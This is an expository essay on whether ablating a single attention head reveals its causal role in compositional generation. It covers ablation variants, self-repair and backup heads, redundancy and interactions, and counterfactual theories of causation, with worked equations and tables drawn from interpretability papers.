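# Whether ablating a single attention head reveals its causal role in compositional generation

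## Attention heads, ablation and compositional generation

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image) into a sequence of vectors and refines those vectors layer by layer. Most large language models and many image generators are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which read from some token positions and write a vector to others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who investigate how trained networks compute their outputs, often study a head by ablating it, which means switching it off and measuring how much worse the model performs. Compositional generation, in which a model combines known parts into something new, usually involves several heads in sequence. Suppose a model stops placing red squares above blue circles when one head is ablated. Whether this shows that the head handles "above"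 depends on how the task is divided among the heads.

### How a head computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that much later work borrows. At each token position, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents that token. Every attention head and every MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, then adds to it. Because components only add to the stream, a head's contribution stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

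Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ it may read from, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

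Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. In a text-to-image model, some heads do cross-attention, where the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the prompt. The arithmetic is otherwise the same.

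Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining the results of all its heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer as letting each head write separately. An attention layer is then a plain sum over heads:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j$$

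This is what makes it possible to speak of removing one head at all, since each head has its own term.

### Ablation as a change to the sum

To ablate head $a$, an experimenter replaces its term with an uninformative value, such as zeros or the head's average output, and lets the rest of the forward pass run without retraining. With $S$ as the score of interest (accuracy, say, or the probability of the right answer), the single-head effect is

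$$E_a = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{ablated}}$$

A positive number means that the model did worse without the head. A negative one means that it did better, which does happen.

$E_a$ measures the head's total effect. Later layers read the altered stream and compute something different from it, so the subtraction includes those changes as well and doesn't isolate one term of a sum. The head's direct effect is the part of its output that bears on the answer without passing through any later component. A language model produces its answer by multiplying the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of the right token is also nearly a sum, with one share per component, and the head's share is its direct effect. The sum is not exact because a normalisation step just before the end rescales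 the whole stream.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components make up for about 0.3 of the loss, which is called self-repair. Ablation alone would therefore understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

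A head can also be necessary for an output without directly affecting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small hypothetical circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The head has no direct effect on the answer because it acts only through the neuron, but the completion fails without it.

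### Necessary and sufficient

Ablating a head tests whether the model needs it when everything else is in place, but not whether the head would be sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose components A and B feed a third component, C. If C works only when both inputs are right (an AND gate), each input is necessary but not sufficient, so breaking either one ruins the output, but repairing only one in a broken run doesn't restore it. If C needs only one good input (an OR gate), either input is sufficient and neither is necessary, so breaking only one does no harm, even though repairing either would rescue a broken run.

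Experimenters test sufficiency in two main ways. In activation patching, they run the model on a corrupted input, insert a component's output from a clean run, and check whether this restores the right answer. This can overstate what late components do on their own, because the inserted output includes information the component read from earlier layers in the clean run. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, patching in the neuron alone restores "Prize", although the neuron depends on the head. The other way is to ablate everything except the supposed circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, set all other components to zero and checked whether the circuit still reproduced the behaviour.

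Evidence for a published circuit may show that its heads are sufficient for a behaviour without showing that each one is necessary. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) found redundant heads in their model and deliberately looked for a minimal sufficient circuit, a small set of heads that can account for the behaviour alone. The full model might still work without a given head from such a circuit.

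### What compositional generation asks of a model

Compositional generation means producing an output that combines known parts or operations in the way the input specifies. A standard example in text is SCAN, a data set Lake and Baroni proposed in 2018, which pairs simple English commands with action sequences, such as "turn left twice" with LTURN LTURN. A prompt can also define the operation itself, as in the task Tang and colleagues used. Suppose the prompt says that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and that "B S D" means pink blue pink. The model has to work out that S gives the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so for "A S B" it should answer blue red blue.

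Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models lines such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. The expected answer is 7, which requires ordinary addition and then an extra step of adding one.

The image example comes from Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained text-to-image models on prompts like "red square above and to the left of blue circle", with three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. They scored colour, shape, the pairing of colour with shape, and the spatial relation separately. In an ablation, separate scores help distinguish a head whose removal spoils the shapes from one whose removal puts the right shapes in the wrong places.

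A model might pass any of these tasks by remembering similar examples. To rule that out, researchers hold some combinations out of training. Tang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts and tested on 2,000 others. A colour assignment or a function in the test set could have appeared in training, but the whole combination had not. The model still reached 94% accuracy. Ye and colleagues used models that others had trained, so they could not control the training data. Instead, when measuring accuracy, they excluded test items whose answer appeared among the worked examples, so that copying an earlier answer would fail.

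Success on held-out combinations is called compositional generalisation, but there is more than one kind. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers had disagreed about whether networks are compositional partly because they meant different things by the word. They distinguish five tests: whether a model recombines known parts and rules, whether it handles longer sequences than it trained on, whether it composes locally or globally, whether its answers stay the same when words are replaced with synonyms, and whether it favours rules or exceptions during training.

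A model can do well on one held-out set and fail another. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, trained T5-base, a mid-sized transformer, on SCAN from scratch. It scored 100% on the held-out commands built around "jump around right", 7.5% on longer sequences and 0% on the "add jump" split, where the model has learned "jump" in isolation and must use it inside longer commands. The same architecture with prior training on a large text collection scored 93.6% on "add jump" but only 13.5% on longer sequences. Having seen "jump" in English sentences cannot fully explain the improvement, since a model that had previously learned only to translate German into French also improved on "add jump", from 2.9% to 62.7%. Still, a pretrained model's held-out examples are known to be absent only from its later training, and nobody can be sure what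 the earlier data contained.

A good score also doesn't show how a model produced its images. Wang and colleagues compared two image models that encoded prompts differently. One gave each word a fixed random vector plus a marker of its position. The other used a pretrained text encoder, which mixes information from the whole sentence into every word. The first model placed objects correctly 84% of the time and the second 81%. When the prompts had an extra "the" before the second object, the first scored 86% and the second 50%. The second model got the spatial relation largely from the vector of the second shape word, and the extra word disturbed that vector. Blocking this model's attention to the relation words had little effect, so that test alone would not have shown where the model got the relation.

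### When heads work through other heads

A later head reads a residual stream that contains the outputs of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues classify the ways an earlier output can affect the later head by whether it enters through the query, key or value matrix. Q-composition changes the later head's queries and K-composition changes its keys, so both affect where it attends. V-composition changes its values, which affects what information it moves.

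The main example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A. This takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head writes information about each token to the position after it, so B's position carries information about A. When A appears again, the induction head's query matches that information at B's position, and the head copies B to the output. The induction head therefore relies entirely on the earlier head to find the right position.

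Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, measured such dependence by cutting one route at a time. The task was a symbolic version of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. In a model with two layers and one head in each, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from what the second head used for its queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100%, 93% and 27% respectively. A different model, with both heads in a single layer, solved the same task perfectly with no such chain. One head raised both names, the other raised the right name and lowered the wrong one, and the sum gave the answer. The same behaviour can thus come from heads in series or heads side by side, and an ablation means something different in each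 case. (Every possible sequence was in the training data, so these results concern how heads combine and not whether a model generalises.)

The arithmetic task shows how easily a search can miss an early head. Ye and colleagues used path patching on the nine-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2. They replaced a head's output with its output on an ordinary-addition prompt and let the change reach only chosen later components. When the change could reach only the final logits, ten heads stood out. Some of these attended from the last equals sign back to the answers in the worked examples. A further group, earlier in the chain, appeared only when Ye and colleagues redirected the change to the values of those heads. At each surprising answer, such as the 3 in 1+1=3, the earlier heads attend to the equals sign just before it. Ye and colleagues infer that the earlier heads detect the mismatch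 between the expected and given answers, and that the later heads retrieve this information and write the instruction to add one.

### Dependence, contribution and computation

The question "what does this head do?" includes three separate questions: whether the behaviour depends on the head, whether the head contributes when the model is running normally, and what the head computes.

Single-head ablation most directly tests whether the model depends on the head, and the result applies only to the inputs, score and replacement value used. Estimating how much the head contributes requires measurements on the intact model, such as its direct effect, or path patching if it works through other heads. A head may contribute a lot and still be dispensable, as in the case where ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 caused a loss of only 0.2. Ablation can also overstate a head's contribution,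 because an unnatural replacement value can disrupt later layers even if the head was adding little of use.

It is harder still to show what a head computes. In the image model with random word vectors, Wang and colleagues blocked one head's attention to the relation words, and spatial accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had a negligible effect. This is strong evidence that spatial accuracy depends on that head, but accuracy would also fall if the head only switched on a later head that did the spatial work. Another experiment gave better evidence for their account, in which the head marks the region where an object belongs. They fed the head's output, together with position information, into a later head that handles shapes. The later head then attended from the marked places to the word "square", but showed no clear pattern without the inserted output.

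A head may also not perform a single computation. Elhage and colleagues observed that in one-layer models, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because it handles both phrases with the same weights. Ablating it would harm two unrelated completions and remove an error. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where theory specifies the correct computation in advance. Some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and some served several factors at once. The theory constrains only the heads' combined output, so any one head's attention map can look meaningless even when the sum of the heads carries out the predicted computation precisely.

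## What removing one component can show in principle

Ablating a head measures how the model would have scored on the same input if that head had written something uninformative. Researchers usually also want to know whether the head helped cause the output. To infer this from an ablation, they rely on a counterfactual theory of causation that philosophers have debated for fifty years. The theory's known weaknesses also arise in neural networks, where they affect which heads an ablation study finds.

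### Causes as difference-makers

The best-known version of the theory is in Lewis's *Causation* (1973). An event e depends causally on an event c if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred. When both events actually happened, the first condition is automatically true, so only the second needs checking. To check it, Lewis considers the possible world most like ours in which c does not occur. Normally that world has the same history as ours until just before c, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents c, and later events follow from that change.

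An ablation follows this recipe almost literally. The replaced output is the small violation, and the later layers compute what follows from it. Interpretability researchers can therefore run the counterfactual case, whereas a historian can only guess what would have happened without an assassination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers this control a good reason to keep using counterfactual methods on networks, but he objects to what researchers infer from them.

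Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. On his account, c also causes e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e, even if e would have happened without c. A researcher who concludes that a head has no causal role because ablating it changed nothing is therefore equating causation with dependence, a simpler theory that Lewis rejected.

### Redundant causes

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so the breaking depends on neither throw. This is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinion about what to count as a cause in them.

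Mueller argues that interpretability researchers can't ignore redundant causes, since redundancy is common in trained networks. He imagines two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum activation. When one is already active, the other adds very little, so ablating either one alone barely changes the third neuron's activation. A search that tests one component at a time would therefore discard both.

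Preemption is an asymmetric version of the same problem. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim only if the trainee does not. The trainee shoots, and that shot is plainly the cause of death, yet the victim would have died without it. Backup heads, whose contribution grows when another head is ablated, fit this pattern.

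If a backup head compensates fully for the main head, ablating the main head leaves the answer unchanged. As Lewis observed, the effect in such a case depends on neither cause, so a simple ablation search misses both heads. Mueller writes that it would find the preempting cause, here the main head, and miss only the backup, which isn't quite right when compensation is full. Ablation detects the main head only if the backup doesn't compensate fully, or if the experimenter measures something closer to the head than the final answer.

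Hitchcock's treatment suggests a better experiment. Let $T$, $B$ and $V$ be 1 if the trainee shoots, the supervisor shoots and the victim dies:

$$B = 1 - T, \qquad V = \max(T, B)$$

In the actual case, $T=1$, so $B=0$ and $V=1$. Setting $T$ to 0 makes $B=1$, so $V$ stays at 1. But if we also hold $B$ at its actual value of 0, $V$ becomes 0. The transformer equivalent is to ablate a head while freezing later heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that no backup head can compensate.

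Freezing doesn't help with Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock is already on its way in the actual case. Hitchcock offers a weaker test that lets us first change other variables, as long as the outcome and the route under study stay as they were. Removing Billy's throw is allowed because the bottle still breaks, and without his throw, the breaking depends on Suzy. The equivalent test for two heads is to ablate one and then measure the effect of the other.

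It is unclear how often pure overdetermination occurs. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, although researchers had found preemption. When several components promote the same answer, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Even if a redundant component has a small effect rather than none, researchers may still miss it, because they generally keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold. Mueller does not accept that missing a few components is harmless. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, searches that remove one component at a time will miss those kinds in particular.

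### When a chain of dependence breaks

Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, which Mueller shows with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

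Philosophers disagree about whether the boulder caused the survival. Lewis's definition of causation by chains of dependence implies that it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he later defended this by arguing that we confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did. Hitchcock accepts the intuition that it didn't, and denies that causation is transitive. An experimenter needn't choose, because both sides agree that survival doesn't *depend* on the boulder.

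A transformer could have the same structure. Suppose head A copies a wrong word into the residual stream and head B suppresses it. Ablating B lets the wrong word through and makes the answer wrong, so the answer depends on B. B's suppression depends on A, because without A there is nothing to suppress. But ablating A leaves the answer intact, so someone who combined the two dependencies would wrongly predict that the answer depends on A.

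Mueller gives sufficient conditions, taken from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, for inferring that A causes the answer when A causes B and B causes the answer. The conditions are that every path from A to the answer runs through B and that A can bring about every value B might take. Individual heads rarely meet them, because the residual stream carries A's output past B to later layers. Every path does run through the entire residual stream at the end of a layer, but that is too coarse a unit to explain much.

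A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final answer can therefore leave out the steps that build an intermediate result. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included an attention feature (a unit that researchers extract from the activations of an attention layer) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, so it was unclear what activated it. Mueller repeated the search, this time scoring components by their effect on the feature's activation. He found features for particular numbers, which fed features for number sequences, which fed features for increasing sequences. Researchers who study compositional generation often want to explain intermediate steps like these.

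### Two heads, three ways to combine

A small example makes the problem of redundancy exact. Two heads, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are each either on (1) or off (0). In the intact model both are on. Consider three models that combine them differently to produce the answer's score:

| | $3\max(h_1,h_2)$ | $3h_1h_2$ | $1.5h_1+1.5h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both heads on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score with one head ablated | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
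| Score with both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating one head | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Effect of ablating both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each head | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects. Some authors use the opposite sign. In the first model it is $3-0-0=+3$, because the damage appears only when both heads are gone. In the second it is $3-3-3=-3$, because ablating either head already does all the damage. The first two models are the OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda described. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the third, which they call an ADDER gate.

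In the first model, each head has a single-ablation effect of 0, the same as a head with no connection to the task, so a null result does not show that a head is irrelevant. A large effect can also mislead. In the second model, the effects add up to 6 points but the total score is only 3, so they cannot be read as shares of the score.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the effect of removing a head over every order in which the heads could be removed. In the first model, removing a head lowers performance by 0 if it goes first and by 3 if it goes last, an average of 1.5. In the second, the drop is 3 if it goes first and 0 if it goes last, which also averages 1.5. In the third, the drop is always 1.5. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but averaging hides whether the heads are substitutes, partners or independent contributors.

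Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose reporting three numbers for each component. Uniqueness is the smallest gain the component brings in any context. Redundancy is its gain when acting alone minus that smallest gain. Synergy is its largest gain in any context minus its gain alone. For a head in the three models, these numbers are, in that order, (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1.5, 0, 0), so the models no longer look alike.

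Running the test in both directions, restoring heads as well as ablating them, takes less computation. With both heads off, restoring one gains 3 points in the first model, none in the second and 1.5 in the third. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that corrupting components in a clean run can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while restoring components in a corrupted run can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. They also show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour needs only one branch of each OR gate, so a search that rewards small circuits will drop a working head because it is redundant.

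Real heads write vectors and aren't simply on or off, so the gap between the two directions also depends on the experiment. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses patching in a component's output from a different prompt. In this case, the gap is exactly an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Its size has an upper bound proportional to how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the relevant range, the gap is zero.

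They measured this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.509. Agreement between the two directions may therefore mean only that the prompts were very similar.

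### Interactions of every order

With more than two heads, ablating pairs may not be enough. If three heads produce a score of $3\max(h_1,h_2,h_3)$, ablating any one or two of them doesn't change the score. Only ablating all three shows that they matter.

The Möbius transform extends the idea of an interaction to sets of any size. Let $E_M$ be the loss in score from ablating a set of heads $M$ together, with $E_\emptyset=0$. The interaction of a set $T$ is

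$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|} E_A$$

For a single head this is just its single-ablation effect. For two heads it is $E_{12}-E_1-E_2$, as in the table. For three it is

$$I_{123} = E_{123} - E_{12} - E_{13} - E_{23} + E_1 + E_2 + E_3$$

which is what remains of the triple effect after subtracting all the single effects and pair interactions. In the three-head example, every single effect and pair interaction is 0 and $I_{123}=3$. The transform also works in reverse, so that the effect of any joint ablation is the sum of the interactions inside it:

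$$E_M = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T$$

Single ablations give only the terms that involve one head. A head's Shapley value is the sum of its shares of all the terms that include it, where each term is split equally among its heads. This explains the bottom row of the table, where $0+\tfrac{3}{2}$, $3-\tfrac{3}{2}$ and $1.5+0$ all equal 1.5.

Measuring every interaction is hopeless in practice. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about $2\times10^{43}$ sets.

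### Dormant backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid the full count in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by asking only which other heads become important once a known set of heads $P$ is removed. They prove two propositions about this question.

The first proposition is that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head, as long as we examine each head only in the intact model. The proof builds an example. Let $q$ be 1 when $P$ is present and 0 when it is not, let $a$ be the activation of a backup head, and let the model add the following amount to the score of the right answer:

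$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

A second, irrelevant head is as active as the backup but does not appear in the formula. With $P$ present, $q=1$ and the expression equals 1 whatever $a$ is, so ablating or slightly changing either head leaves the output unchanged. Activations, single ablations and gradient-based methods therefore can't distinguish the two heads. When $P$ is removed, the expression becomes $a$. Ablating the backup then removes the whole output, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

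When $q$ and $a$ are both 0 or 1, the formula equals $\max(q,a)$, so this is the first model from the table with $P$ in place of one head. The proposition shows that such a case can exist, but not how often it does. It also covers only evidence from activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. Reading the weights, or testing the model on inputs where $P$ is inactive, might still reveal the backup. Real backups may also be partly active in the intact model and so leave some trace.

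The second proposition concerns what we learn by removing $P$ first. The effect of ablating a head $u$ after $P$ has gone is $E_{P\cup\{u\}}-E_P$. If we write both terms as sums of interactions, every interaction that doesn't involve $u$ appears in both and cancels. What remains is

$$E_{P\cup\{u\}} - E_P = E_u + \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq P} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

So the change in $u$'s effect is exactly the sum of its interactions of every order with the heads in $P$. Measuring this change doesn't require measuring each interaction separately. After running the intact model and the model without $P$, researchers need only two more ablations for each candidate head, one with $P$ present and one without. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much the size of their effect grew when $P$ was removed, and used this ranking to recover known backup heads in GPT-2 small.

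However, interactions can cancel in a sum, which matters for heads that work in sequence. Suppose $u$ is a backup for head 1 but needs input from head 2, so that the score is $3\max(h_1, h_2u)$. If we remove only head 1, ablating $u$ lowers the score by 3, which reveals the backup. If we remove heads 1 and 2 together, $u$ has lost its input, so ablating it doesn't change the score. The pair interaction between $u$ and head 1 is $+3$, the interaction among all three is $-3$, and the two cancel. The method finds backups for a chosen set of heads, and if that set is too large, removing it can also disable the backup.

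### When dependence is enough

A researcher who wants to prune a model or edit its behaviour, rather than explain it, might argue that they only need to know how removing a head changes the output. Mueller partly agrees, writing that for editing or pruning, it may be enough to consider only components that directly affect the output.

Ablating a single head can show whether the model works without it. If an engineer plans to delete one head, leave the rest of the model unchanged and run it on the same kind of input, the ablation tests exactly that change. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the head was idle or had a perfect backup, because the model works without it in both cases.

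In the first model of the table, each head has an effect of 0 when deleted alone, but an engineer who deletes both loses the whole score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues state more generally that the effect of a joint ablation is the sum of the single effects plus all the interactions within the set, and that the single effects don't determine the interactions. In GPT-2 small, they found that ablating all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of a known circuit reduced it by about 4.8. The other 118 heads increased this preference when the circuit was intact but decreased it when the circuit was missing. An engineer can reduce the risk of such errors by measuring every remaining head again after each deletion. In the redundant pair, this would show that the second head became indispensable once the first was deleted.

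The reply also depends on the inputs staying the same. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict country names. Either component might seem dispensable on a narrow set of questions that contain both kinds of term, but the first would be essential on a question with only geographical terms. Compositional tasks are especially prone to this problem because they present familiar parts in combinations that the model, and perhaps the tester, has not seen before.

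Whether an ablation result is useful for editing depends on the edit. If the edit is to switch off one head to suppress a behaviour, a null result means the edit will fail. The head may still contribute to the behaviour, and switching it off together with its backup might work. If the edit is meant to change what the model produces, such as placing objects below instead of above, the engineer needs to know where the model represents the relation and in what form. Showing that the behaviour depends on a head doesn't establish either, and Mueller cites evidence that the components with the largest causal effects are not the most effective places to edit.

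## How the ablation is carried out and measured

Ablating a head means replacing its output with another vector, and the choice of vector can change the measured effect several-fold. The result also depends on where in the code the replacement happens, how the experimenter scores the model's output, and which other heads serve as a comparison.

### What goes in the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zero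 ablation is equivalent to deleting the head, and mean ablation to replacing it with a constant.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting a head's output at position $i$ into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt $x$:

$$h(x)_i = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_i(x)$. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 9 and 11. Later layers were trained on values near 10, so setting the number to zero may make them fail even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no useful information. Mean ablation sets the number to 10 and removes only the variation.

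The mean may also be a value the head never outputs. If a head outputs +1 for "above" and −1 for "below", its mean over equal numbers of each is 0. The reference set affects what mean ablation removes. Averaging over prompts that all say "above" keeps the relation and removes other details, while averaging over both relations removes the relation too.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged outputs separately at each token position. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so the average there can still identify a single prompt. To prevent this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

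Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random. Later layers then receive a vector that the head does produce, but that may contradict the rest of the residual stream. Counterfactual ablation chooses the other prompt deliberately, so that it differs only in the information under study. If the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, for example, researchers change the names and keep the rest of the prompt. This limits the contradiction, but it tests only the information that differs between the two prompts. Changing "above" to "below" tests whether the head carries the relation, and changing "red" to "blue" tests whether it carries the colour. For some tasks, no suitable second prompt exists.

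### Optimal ablation

A replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the head supplied about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it into a state that never occurred in training.

The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a model has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures the value of the component's information.

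To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, let $M_h(x,a)$ be its prediction when head $h$ outputs $a$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ measure the difference between two predictions. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts for the task. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

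No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a smaller average loss than $a^*$. By definition, $a^*$ has the smallest average loss of any constant, including zero and the mean. The loss of a random replacement, as in resample ablation, is the average of the losses of the constants it might insert, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The result doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the prompt.

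Li and Janson compared the methods on the names task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of its 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. They measured $\mathcal{L}$ as the KL divergence between the ablated and intact predictions, which is zero when the two are identical.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a component | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
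| Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual effects | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect disappears when a better constant replaces the zeros. The median may not represent the important heads, since most components matter little to any one task. The averages depend heavily on the components with large effects, and they differ even more, with the zero-ablation average about 17 times the optimal one. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing dominates the effects measured with the older methods.

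The rank correlations matter more to a researcher who only wants to know which heads are important. The ranking from zero ablation agrees least with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, and the ranking from optimal ablation agrees most, even though optimal ablation needs no partner prompts.

Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, and the search for the lowest-loss constant may make it worse. If a constant happens to activate a backup head, its loss will be low and the search will favour it. A small effect under optimal ablation therefore shows that the model can perform well without the head's information, and a large effect shows that no constant can replace the head's output.

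### How far the variants disagree

In an informal 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, two ablation methods led to opposite conclusions. The experimenter wanted to know which head drove a feature, extracted from the model's activations, that responded to repeated words. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the same head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%.

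Mean ablation does not show that the zero-ablation result was an artefact, because the experimenter computed the mean on the same test prompts, all of which contained a repeated pattern. If the head's output signalled that something had been repeated, the mean kept that signal. An average over prompts with and without repetition would have been a better test. The experiment covered one layer and its effect sizes came from one run, so it only illustrates how fragile such a claim can be.

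Zero and mean ablation can agree closely for large groups of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated whole circuits in five language models on six tasks, and the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Both studies ablated several components at once and found large losses, and many of the circuits in the first consisted largely of MLPs. Neither study shows that the two methods would rank single heads the same way.

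A gentler replacement can also be less informative. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of either five supposed reasoning heads or five comparison heads lowered a small reasoning model's score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50. The prompts varied so much in length and content that a representative average was hard to construct. The researchers used zero ablation instead, and took a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads in the sense that it performs much worse when they are removed completely.

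Unnatural activations are hard to avoid, whatever replaces the head's output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, including the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre. Such a departure can be harmless if later layers ignore it, or "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs.

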